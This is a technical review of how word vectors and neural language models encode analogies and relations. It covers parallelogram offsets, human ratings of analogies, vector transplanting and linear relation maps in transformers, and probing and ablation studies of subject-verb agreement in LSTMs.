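1. The strongest patterns in co-occurrence tables already separate meaningful attributes. In the model, the patterns for single attributes are the strongest after the constant, provided that the attributes are weak and about equally strong.
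2. Analogies improve as the vectors get longer and then level off. Each new dimension separates one more attribute until none are left.
3. Logarithms work better than raw ratios. With ratios, products of two strong attributes can come before a weak one. A third attribute with a strength of 0.5 would form a product with royalty of strength 0.32, which is stronger than gender.
4. Analogies survive when researchers remove from the corpus the very word pairs that illustrate them.

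Korchinski and colleagues tested the second and third points on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google set. Their scoring formula allows any word as an answer, including the question words. Logarithms gave higher accuracy than raw ratios and stayed level in long vectors. (They added 0.01 to each ratio before taking the logarithm, which prevents the extreme negative values that spoil plain PMI.)

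The model doesn't need a word for every combination of attributes, which no language has. In a version with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words, which removes almost 98% of the table, and added noise to what remained. The analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. Adding enough further dimensions made them worse, because the extra dimensions contained only noise.

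The model's weak point is that Korchinski and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that attributes are independent. They cite experiments in which people describe words by listing features, but such lists don't show that each feature affects a word's neighbours separately. Real attributes also depend on one another. Words with several meanings, such as *bank*, mix contexts that belong to different lists of attributes, and some attributes apply only to certain kinds of words. Under the model, true offsets would have a cosine of 1, but Fournier and colleagues found much lower values, especially for relations such as synonymy. Inflection fits the model to some extent, while many other relations hardly fit it.

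### Removing the pairs themselves

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*, and the analogies still worked. The offset therefore can't come from sentences that mention the two words together.

The attribute model explains this. Each word has one partner that differs from it only in gender. With eight attributes there are 256 words, so removing the co-occurrences of all such pairs changes one of the 256 entries in each row. *King* still occurs near other male words and *queen* near other female ones, and these entries determine the gender pattern. The strength of that pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance grows at most with the square root of that number, which is 64 for 4,096 words.

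Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Wikipedia table after setting the entries for a relation's word pairs to zero. Accuracy fell only slightly, except with very long vectors, where the zeroed entries added noise.

These experiments count against shifted PMI as an explanation of real vectors. If *king* and *queen* never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity, and the theorem would place them infinitely far apart. Short vectors fill in such missing entries from the rest of the table instead of reproducing them. The experiments also cast doubt on Ethayarajh and colleagues' claim that results on currencies are poor because countries and their currencies rarely occur together. A more likely reason is that words such as *dinar* are themselves rare and name the currencies of several countries, which affects their whole row.

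### Circles instead of parallelograms

Some attributes have more than two values, which may be ordered. Karkada and colleagues extend the theory to months, years and places in their 2026 paper on symmetry. They found that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the time between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August. In the table for the 12 months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the patterns in such a table are always waves. The strongest two rise and fall once a year, a quarter of a cycle apart, and together they arrange the months in a circle. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. US states form something like a distorted map.

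When words lie on a circle, a regular relation can have a different offset for each pair. The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. If the months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 with January at (1, 0), then February is at (0.87, 0.5) and July is at (−1, 0). For the question *January* : *February* :: *July* : ?, the parallelogram rule gives (−1.13, 0.5), which is closest to June, not August. Equal offsets are therefore a sign of separate attributes that add up, but vectors can encode a relation without them.

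The circle of months is as robust as the analogies. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, and vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. (They left out *May*, which is also a verb.) Other words also depend on the time of year. *Ski* occurs more often with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* the other way round. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the order could not be recovered from the number words *one* to *seventeen*.

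Karkada and colleagues also show that a table can contain both circles and parallelograms if it combines a seasonal attribute with yes-or-no ones. Attributes that form a hierarchy, such as *animal*, *bird* and *ostrich*, produce other geometric structures in language models, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

### What a regular offset is evidence of

In the analogy test, the researcher does the arithmetic; word2vec never subtracts *man* from *king* during training. Vectors that Karkada and colleagues computed directly from *M*\* were almost as accurate on the test as word2vec's, and they could reflect only regularities in which words occur near which others in the text. An answer of *queen* shows that the neighbours of *king* and *queen* in this corpus differ in roughly the way those of *man* and *woman* do, or, where the scoring artefacts apply, only that *queen* is close to *king*.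 Neither requires anything like reasoning about royalty and gender.

A relation can also be regular in the world without producing a regular offset. Nearly every country has one capital and one official currency, but the analogy rule usually finds well-known capitals and rarely finds currencies. The vectors line up for capitals but mostly not for currencies because of how Wikipedia articles discuss each.

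## Analogy offsets in large language models and in human judgement

The parallelogram model began as a theory of how people reason. Regular offsets in co-occurrence statistics don't show that people compare offsets when they judge an analogy, or that a language model does when it completes one. Researchers have tested these two claims with different kinds of experiment.

### Do people judge relations by offsets?

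If relations are offsets, two word pairs should seem more analogous the more closely their offsets match. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, asked people to rate the similarity of the relations in two word pairs from 1 to 7. They collected ratings for 6,200 comparisons from ten families of relations and correlated them with the cosines between offsets in word2vec and GloVe. The cosines predicted the ratings best for pairs of a person and an instrument, such as *soldier* and *gun*, and failed completely for synonyms and opposites. This isn't surprising, because synonyms have short offsets that could point in any direction, and the offset from *hot* to *cold* is the exact reverse of the one from *cold* to *hot*, although both are pairs of opposites.

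The cosine between two offsets is also the same whichever pair comes first. To test whether order affects people's judgements, Chen and colleagues showed participants one pair, let them think about its relation, and then showed them the other. They tested 500 comparisons in both orders, with about 50 ratings for each order. Order made a significant difference in 77 comparisons, while chance would produce about 25. The mean rating was 4.76 with *angry* : *smile* first and *exhausted* : *run* second, but 2.36 in the opposite order. Someone who starts with *angry* : *smile* may think that angry people don't want to smile, just as exhausted people don't want to run. Someone who starts with *exhausted* : *run* may think that running exhausts people, but smiling doesn't make anyone angry. Most comparisons showed no detectable effect of order, so the asymmetry is probably not typical.

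In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of three word pairs that they expected to violate the triangle inequality. In one set, *mother* : *baby* forms a good analogy with both *nurse* : *patient* and *frog* : *tadpole*, but *nurse* : *patient* and *frog* : *tadpole* form a poor one. Across all sets, the two good analogies had mean ratings of 5.44 and 5.43, and the poor one had a mean of 2.99. The cosines between offsets did not differ significantly among the three analogies.

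As with associations between single words, whether this violates the inequality depends on how ratings are converted to distances. If distance is 7 minus the rating, the two short distances add up to 3.13, which is less than the long one (4.01) and so violates the inequality. If distance is 8 minus the rating, they add up to 5.13, which is more than the long one (5.01) and so doesn't. The cosines fail to predict the ratings regardless of the conversion, though 12 sets written for the purpose can't show how common this failure is.

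Chen and colleagues conclude that better vectors can't overcome these violations, which is true if a model gives each pair one fixed offset and always compares offsets in the same way. But *mother* and *baby* are related in at least two ways, by care and by parenthood, and people seem to pick the relation that suits the comparison. A model could also select a relation before comparing pairs, much as Luce's rule adds a choice of response to symmetric similarities.

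### Producing analogies and recognising good ones

People may also answer analogy questions without using offsets. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 test of this by Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, who used 26,265 human answers to 846 questions of the form *a* : *a*\* :: *b* : ?. They compared the parallelogram with two simpler rules. One ranks words by their closeness to *b*. The other picks words near *b* if *a* is closer to *a*\* than to *b*, and words near *a*\* otherwise. The parallelogram predicted the most common answers fairly well, but the simpler rules fitted the full distribution better. Peterson and colleagues concluded that the parallelogram may not be a good model of how people produce analogies.

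Liu and colleagues suspected that people are not very good at producing analogies. They gave the same questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemma 3 27B, and collected 40 answers per question from each. They recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies from 1 to 7. For *enigma* : *puzzlement* :: *explosion* : ?, for example, the models' answer *shock* got 6.38, and the best human answer, *chaos*, got 5.62.

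Five of the six models had higher average ratings than people, but only by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The advantage came from avoiding weak answers. The most common answer to a question made up 85% of the models' responses and 64% of people's. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people and two did worse. Part of the difference may come from the sampling settings, which prevented the four open models from giving very unlikely words.

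The parallelogram still didn't win overall. These are the shares of answers that each rule places among its top 0.1% of words, or about 2,200 out of 2.2 million, using GloVe vectors:

| Rule | People's answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelogram | 78% | 86% |
| Closeness to *b* | 84% | 89% |
| Closeness to *b* or *a*\* | 80% | 85% |

Liu and colleagues nevertheless defend the parallelogram because of the ratings. For each question, they calculated how much better people rated the models' answers than the human ones, and used a regression to find what predicted the difference. Models had a larger advantage when their answers had more parallel offsets (a standardised coefficient of 0.21) and when they used rarer words (−0.19 for frequency). Closeness to *b* predicted a slightly smaller advantage (−0.10). On this view, the parallelogram describes which analogies people find good,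 even if they often produce others.

This conclusion differs from that of 2020 mainly because it answers a different question, and the earlier finding about production still holds. (Griffiths is an author of all three studies.) The effect is small. Across individual analogies, the cosine between offsets correlated with the ratings at 0.19, accounting for about 4% of the variation. Liu and colleagues then trained a transformation of the GloVe vectors on 123,454 analogies to make their parallelograms more exact. With it, the parallelogram rule ranked 9.8% of human answers first, up from 4.8%. They consider this their strongest evidence that people's judgements follow the geometry of relations. But the training analogies came from the same taxonomy of relations as most of the test questions, so the transformation may simply have learned those relations. The study doesn't address the 2017 findings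 on order and the triangle inequality.

The models' good answers also don't show that they use parallelograms internally. When Liu and colleagues measured offsets in the hidden states of the four open models, the coefficients for predicting ratings were only 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19 in GloVe. A model could still use an offset at one step of its computation, and this kind of test would probably miss it.

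### Moving a vector from one prompt to another

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes every position separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for offsets among these additions, mostly in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers.

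They gave the model one solved example, that the capital of France is Paris, and asked for the capital of Poland. To follow its progress, they applied the output matrix, which normally turns only the final hidden state into word probabilities, to the state after every layer. In the middle layers the most probable word was *Poland*, and at layer 19 it changed to *Warsaw*. The feedforward part of that layer had added a vector *o*, so that roughly

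$$h_{\textit{Poland}} + o \approx h_{\textit{Warsaw}}$$

This resembles the word2vec offset between a country and its capital, but here the network does the addition itself. To test whether *o* works for other countries, Merullo and colleagues transplanted it:

1. They recorded *o* while the model answered the question about Poland.
2. They gave the model a meaningless repeating text, *table mug free China table mug free China table mug free*, which it would normally continue with *China*.
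3. They replaced the feedforward outputs in the last six layers with *o*.
4. They checked whether *Beijing* became more probable.

A vector recorded from a question about Poland should not favour *Beijing* by itself. If *Beijing* appears, the vector must have combined with the state for *China* to produce it, and simply disturbing the network is unlikely to have that effect. Across all countries, the average rank of the correct capital improved from about tenth to third, and the correct capital came first 21.3% of the time. Similar vectors put the capitalised form of a word first 53.5% of the time and the past tense of a verb first 7.8% of the time. For capitals, the most common failure was that little changed.

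The clearest result came from a task in which GPT-2 Medium had to answer with a capitalised colour. Its accuracy was 41%, and removing the top third of its feedforward parts lowered this to 4.5%. Adding the capitalising vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting the vector reduced it to zero. One fixed vector could therefore replace much of what several layers contributed to the task. In the larger GPT-J, though, adding a vector in this way worked well only for capital letters and had weak effects for capital cities and the past tense.

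Merullo and colleagues found the switch from argument to answer only in one-to-one relations. It didn't occur for people and their nationalities, for example, where many people share an answer. Adding the same vector to two different states leaves them as far apart as before, so an offset can't move all French people to a single point. A single offset also can't map opposites to each other in both directions. If it led from *possible* to *impossible* and back again, adding it twice would have no effect, so it would have to be zero. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) develops a theory for the cases where addition works. In this theory, a transformer extracts a vector for the task from the examples and adds it to the vector of the query word.

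### From offsets to linear maps

A matrix can do what an offset can't, because it can discard the differences between two French people and keep what they share. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore approximated each relation by

$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here *s* is the hidden state at the subject, such as *Miles Davis*, and *F*(*s*) is the final state from which the model predicts *trumpet*. *W* describes how the final state changes when *s* changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The other terms are a scaling factor, β, and a constant vector, *b*. A pure offset is the special case in which β*W* leaves *s* unchanged.

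Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. In 48% of them, the approximation predicted the same next word as the full model for most subjects. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method agreed with the model more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. Pure offsets did worse than the matrix for every type of relation. This is consistent with the results on capitals, because Merullo and colleagues added their vector at the last position, where the state already stood for *Poland*. An offset from the subject's position must also account for how the information gets to the last position.

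To test use, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. They calculated how *s* would have to change for the answer to become *guitar* instead of *trumpet*, and made that change inside the model:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}\big(F(s') - F(s)\big)$$

where *s*′ is the state for a guitarist. For the relations they examined in detail, this worked about as well as replacing the entire state with the guitarist's. They treat it as causal evidence for the linear maps. However, for almost all relations, the edits succeeded more often than the maps predicted the model's answers. A map can therefore produce a successful edit for a relation even where it describes the model's own computation poorly.

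Later work suggests that these maps are less specific to their relations than they seem. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each map to the subjects of every other relation and found accuracies above 0.7 in several cases. For instance, the map from a capital to its country and the map from a dish to its country both extract something like "country of X". Some matches occur only because the scoring checks just the first token of an answer. A map for the first letter of a word also works for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

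Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, predicted how well a map would work before fitting it. They gave the model the neutral prompt "X is known for", linearly approximated what it would say next, and recorded how highly the approximation ranked the answer for each relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the success of the fitted maps, which ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for capitals. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. So whether a relation looks linear seems to depend largely on how prominent the answer already is in the subject's hidden state.

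They also took the approximation apart. For four relations, they kept the constant *b* and replaced the subject term β*Ws* with one from a different relation or from the neutral prompt. The table gives the number of correct answers:

| Relation | Own subject term | Other relation's term | Neutral prompt | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, 22 countries | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city, 22 countries | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
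| Playing position, 24 athletes | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport, 24 athletes | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The capital is not the largest city in any of the 22 countries, so the constant for capitals must select the capital even when the subject term comes from the other relation. In these four cases, the relation enters the approximation mostly as an added vector, which is close to the original idea of an offset. But Rohweder and colleagues recombined parts of their approximation without changing the model itself, so this is evidence about the approximation and only indirectly about the model.

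### A regular layout and an effect on the output

The parallelogram test also works better on hidden states after irrelevant information is removed. The state for *boat* encodes the word's meaning, its spelling and the fact that it is a singular noun. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) separated meaning from token information using attention heads that copy earlier words in Llama 2 7B. Some of these heads copy a word's meaning and others its exact tokens. Each head has a matrix that determines what it extracts from a hidden state. They summed the matrices of the 80 strongest heads of each type, multiplied the hidden states by each sum, and tested whether *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* has *Beijing* as its nearest neighbour.

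With the matrix for meaning, accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. The matrix for tokens worked better for changes in spelling, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the matrices' 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. The program chose answers only from the words in each task, which is easier than searching the whole vocabulary. But wrong answers were often question words, so the program evidently didn't exclude them, and without that exclusion a correct answer requires fairly parallel offsets.

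Such a layout can arise without any operation that applies a relation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained networks on sequences of digits and found that vector arithmetic worked in 99.2% of cases. For example, the vector for 2 1 7 minus the one for 3 1 0 plus the one for 3 5 0 is closest to the vector for 2 5 7. If a sequence's vector is the sum of one vector for each digit in its position, the unwanted digits cancel, and the arithmetic follows from how the network combines parts.

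Nearest-neighbour accuracy, even at 80%, shows that hidden states have a regular layout, but not that the model finds *Beijing* by moving along an offset, because here too the researcher does the arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues showed an effect on the output by transplanting a vector, which made *Beijing* more probable, although the correct capital came first in only about a fifth of cases. Neither result implies the other, because a model may not use a regular direction in its hidden states, and a vector can change the output without being part of a parallelogram.

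### Which vector does the model normally use?

A vector that is effective may not be the one the model normally uses. The vector for capitals came from an ordinary run of the model, which makes it more credible than a direction that researchers construct. But that run used a single prompt about Poland, and the model may produce "Beijing" in another way. Merullo and colleagues mention work by Geva and co-workers on a different mechanism for recalling facts and say that it is unclear how the two mechanisms interact. They did show that feedforward layers matter for recall. After they removed 24 of these layers from the large model BLOOM, its accuracy on the colour task fell to 1% when it had to capitalise the answer, but by only 17% when it could copy the answer from the prompt. However, removing whole layers does not show whether the model needs a particular vector in them.

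Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) give direct evidence in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that an effective vector for a relation can differ from a general representation of it. They studied seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. They presented each relation in open questions in English and another language, and in multiple-choice questions in English. From these prompts they built two kinds of vector. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that most increase the probability of the right answer when transplanted into a prompt with scrambled examples. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that respond most similarly to the same relation in different formats, as measured by RSA.

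When they selected the 20 best heads for each purpose, at most four appeared on both lists. Function vectors for the same relation were almost at right angles to each other when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues then added both kinds of vector for opposites to a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with *salty*. The table shows which token gained the most probability in Llama 3.1 70B, in percentage points:

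| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open | *sweet*, +56 | *sweet*, +49 |
| French, open | *su* (as in *sucré*), +31 | *sweet*, +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | *sweet*, +35 |

Function vectors encode the format of the prompts they are extracted from as well as the relation. Concept vectors are more consistent, but their effects are usually smaller, and they don't exist for every relation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found no general representation of "previous" or "next" in the models it tested.

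To show that a model normally uses an offset, researchers would need two further measurements on ordinary prompts. They would first compare the vectors the model adds for Poland, China and other countries, which must be nearly the same if the offset is common. They would then remove the common part during those runs and check that the model stops naming capitals but can still, for instance, name each country's currency.

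## Following hidden states through a sentence in recurrent networks

Some information has to last for several words, whereas a vector for capital cities only has to work at one position in a prompt. In *The boys near the car greet the guy*, the verb is plural because of *boys*, four words earlier. A recurrent network can carry the subject's number to the verb only in its internal state, so researchers can look for it there at every step in between.

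They start with a trained network whose weights no longer change. A program feeds it the sentence and saves the hidden state *h*ₜ after each word. With eight words and a layer of 650 units (the single numbers that make up the state), this gives 5,200 numbers. There are four common ways to make sense of them:

1. Plot the value of one unit from word to word.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the trajectory along the directions in which the states vary most.
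3. Search a large text for other places where the states follow the same pattern.
4. Train a probe at each step to predict a property, such as whether the subject is plural.

All four work with recorded states. Fixed-point analysis, by contrast, studies the update rule that produces them.

### Elman's clusters and trajectories

Jeffrey Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as *woman smash plate*. Each of the 29 words had an input vector with a single 1 in its own position, so the inputs contained no information about which words are alike. Because the next word is never certain, Elman compared the network's output with how often each possible word came next, and the mean cosine between the two was 0.916.

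He then averaged each word's hidden states over all its occurrences and grouped the averages by closeness. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs. The verb branch separated verbs that need an object from those that don't, and the noun branch had smaller branches for humans, animals, food and breakable things.

In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out that averaging can produce such groups without any learning. *Cookie* and *sandwich* both follow *eat*, so even in a network with random weights, their average states would both contain a trace of *eat*. Elman therefore also clustered each of the roughly 27,000 states separately, and no occurrence of a word ended up in another word's branch. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Every word has its own input vector, so an untrained network might also keep the occurrences of a word together, while traces of the preceding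 words arrange the words into categories. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would test this possibility. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that many different measures give similar clusters, which appear to be implicit in the statistics of the sequences.

In another test, Elman replaced *man* with a new word, *zog*, and ran the sentences through the network without further training. *Zog* appeared in the tree where *man* had been. Since training had never adjusted the network's weights for *zog*, its position must come almost entirely from the words before it. Elman therefore warns against treating hidden states as representations of single words.

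A tree of clusters also omits the order in which the hidden states occur. Elman (1991) therefore plotted their trajectories in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, using a network with 70 hidden units. The network was trained on sentences with relative clauses and subject-verb agreement. In *boys who Mary chases feed cats*, it has to predict a plural verb after *chases* to agree with *boys*, although the nearest noun is *Mary*.

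PCA turned the 70 hidden units into 70 components. Elman plotted the second component to compare sentences that differ in number, such as *boy hears boy* and *boys hear boys*. He used the first and third to compare kinds of verb, and the first and eleventh to compare depths of embedding. He concluded that the states encode grammatical relations and the nesting of clauses. He also compared words to the numbers of a combination lock, because each word moves the network into a new state and its effect depends on the words before it.

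The choice of components weakens the evidence. Seventy components can be paired in 2,415 ways, and a researcher who looks through enough plots will probably find one that separates embedded clauses from the rest. The eleventh component could still matter, because a network's output can depend on a direction along which its states vary little. Choosing the components with one set of sentences and testing them on another would help show whether the separation is more than a product of the search.

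### Readable cells

Single units can be examined without projection, and some are surprisingly easy to interpret. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One memory cell starts each line with a high value, which falls with every character until the line ends. Others switch on inside quotation marks or comments, or rise as code is indented further. The quotation cell worked over about 230 characters, although training could only learn directly from dependencies of up to 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

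The networks evidently use information from far back in the text. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than a model that sees only the last 20 characters. The line-length cell would be useful for this, but Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether removing it made the predictions worse.

They present the cells as "several examples" from their best models, without saying what share of all cells is readable or how they chose these. This makes it hard to generalise from them. If a network has 500 cells and each has a 1% chance of matching some property by accident in a short passage, the chance that at least one matches is over 99%. A cell that tracks quotation marks for hundreds of characters is unlikely to be an accident, but it may be very untypical of the network.

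LSTMVis, the visual tool by Strobelt and colleagues, was a response to this reliance on single examples. A user works with it as follows:

1. Select a phrase, such as a noun phrase, and set a threshold. The tool lists the cells whose values stay above the threshold throughout the phrase.
2. Search the data for other phrases in which the same cells are active.
3. Display annotations, such as parts of speech, next to the matches and check whether they have the expected property in common.

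If the matches include many things other than noun phrases, the user has to refine the hypothesis or give it up. This is an improvement on a plot, which doesn't test the hypothesis. However, the search only returns places where the cells are active, so it misses noun phrases during which they are inactive. Finding those as well requires going through an annotated text and counting both kinds of error.

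### Where agreement errors begin

Researchers have studied subject–verb agreement in the most depth, from plotting hidden states to intervening on them. The test compares the probabilities that the network assigns to two verb forms. After *The boys near the car*, the network is right if *greet* is more probable than *greets*. Nouns such as *car*, which come between the subject and verb and differ from the subject in number, are called attractors. The main studies use the same LSTM, a network with two layers of 650 units that Gulordava and co-workers had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word.

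In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) developed step-by-step probing for networks that compute nested arithmetic. Arithmetic suits the method because different strategies produce different intermediate results. For 8 − (5 − 2), a network that keeps a running total would have 8, then 3, then 5. A network that works out the bracket first would have 3 after reading the 2, and would still need to store the 8. Probes can test which of these numbers the hidden states contain at each step.

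In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) applied such probes to subject-verb agreement, first training one probe on the states from all positions. In the cell states of the upper layer, the probe identified the correct grammatical number 91% of the time in sentences where the network gave the correct verb form the higher probability, but only 65% of the time where it gave the wrong form the higher probability. In the lower layer, the figures were 76% and 58%.

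They then trained a separate probe for each step and tested it on every other step. In every sentence, the subject was at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. If the network encodes number in the same way throughout, a probe from step 1 should also work at step 5. Probes from steps 1 to 5 did largely work at each other's steps, at least when the network got the verb right. The probes for steps 0 and 6 worked badly elsewhere. At those two steps the network has just read the subject or the verb, and the form of the word shows its number. A probe's success there is therefore much less informative than its success at *near* or *the*.

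In sentences where the network got the verb wrong, the probes were already less accurate at steps 0 and 1, before the attractor. After the attractor, their accuracy fell below 50%. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the states no longer contain the information, but a probe with two possible answers can be reliably wrong only if it is picking up some information. The attractor always has the opposite number from the subject, so the probe was most likely picking up the attractor's number.

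To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, Giulianelli and colleagues edited the state right after the subject. If *p* is the probability that the probe gives to "plural", *y* is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and *w* holds the probe's weights, the usual form of such a correction is

$$h' = h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

They used η = 0.5. If the subject is plural and the probe gives this a probability of only 0.1, the state moves by 0.45*w*. If the probability is already 0.9, it moves by 0.05*w*. The network then reads the rest of the sentence as usual. The test set had 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, with the same grammar but random words. The numbers of sentences in brackets follow from the percentages:

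| Sentences | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 41 original | 78.1% (32) | 85.4% (35) |
| 369 nonsense | 70.7% (261) | 75.6% (279) |

The rise from 78.1% to 85.4%, which Giulianelli and colleagues call very large, amounts to only three more correct sentences out of 41. The 18 additional nonsense sentences that the network got right are better evidence, though they share the grammar of the 41 originals. The correction also uses the subject's true number, so the network couldn't have made it by itself. The experiment still shows that moving the state along the probe's direction can affect a verb several words later. The effect also spread to parts of the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had not edited, where probes then read the number more accurately.

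A network may make some errors even when the information it needs is intact in its hidden states. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied a network that predicts Basque suffixes. Probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even from states that led to a wrong one, so the network wasn't using that information properly.

### Removing the number units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for individual units that store number. They set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the agreement test with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Only two units, 776 and 988, consistently brought accuracy down to about chance in the difficult sentences. A dash in the table means a loss of less than 10%:

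| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The boy greets …* | 100% | – | – |
| *The boy near the cars greets …* | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| *The boys near the car greet …* | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| *The boys near the cars greet …* | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| *The boy near the cars kindly greets …* | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| *The boys near the car kindly greet …* | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
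| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. To see how they keep the number, one has to look at how an LSTM updates a cell:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

The forget gate *f* controls how much of the old value the cell keeps, and the input gate *i* controls how much of the new candidate value it adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Suppose *boy* sets the singular unit's cell to −1. If *f* is 1 and *i* is 0 at *near*, *the* and *cars*, the cell is still −1 when the network has to predict the verb. If *f* were 0 and *i* were 1 at *cars*, the grammatical number of *cars* would replace that of *boy*. Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and found that both units behave much like the first case.

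Setting a unit to zero can push a network into a state that never occurs naturally. This is less of a concern for the singular unit because its input gate opens mainly for singular subjects, so its cell is probably already close to zero after plural ones.

The network still handles easy sentences without these two units because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on the states of all the other units at the subject, then tested it on later words. The probe was accurate for a few words, but at the second noun it gave the wrong number almost every time. This fits the below-chance accuracies in Giulianelli and colleagues' study. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten units that hold the number of the most recent noun. Removing these ten lowered accuracy on easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

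They also noticed that the two long-range units almost always encoded the right number, even when the network preferred the wrong verb, which would mean the error came from interference by the ten short-range units. Giulianelli and colleagues, in contrast, trace many errors to the subject. Their probe used whole layers, which mix both kinds of unit, so the two accounts may be compatible. Testing the two long-range units alone on the sentences the network got wrong in Giulianelli and colleagues' study would help decide whether they are.

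The number units need a signal for when to store and when to update. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal by training a regression to predict how deep each word is in the sentence's grammatical structure. Words further along in a sentence also tend to be deeper, so they selected words for which position and depth were unrelated. The regression reached an R² of 0.85 on new data. Removing all the units with the largest regression weights at once lowered accuracy in most of the sentences with an intervening noun.

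The activity of one of these units, number 1150, rises between a subject and its verb and drops right after the verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are unusually strong and positive, and those to their input gates are unusually strong and negative. So while unit 1150 is active, it helps the number units keep the information they hold. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network uses real grammatical structure to some extent. The evidence is strong for the number units but weaker for unit 1150. In the first experiment they removed each unit individually, and removing 1150 did not have an effect like removing 776 or 988, apparently because other units can perform part of its function.

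These findings come from one network, although Lakretz and colleagues report that the key ones held for versions with other random starting values and settings. The choice of test sentences also matters, because removing the singular unit hardly affected average performance on Wikipedia sentences, and a researcher who used only natural text might have missed it.

### When the probe does the work

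Lakretz and colleagues removed units, but most studies rely on probes alone. A large enough probe can learn a task by itself, even if the network has not organised its states for that task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it in all sentences. If *boy* has label 7, it has label 7 everywhere. The network had no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

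$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 92%. Their selectivities are 27 and 5 points, so the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar part-of-speech accuracy. The Basque study used neural networks with two hidden layers as probes, so some of the information it recovered may reflect what the probes had learned.

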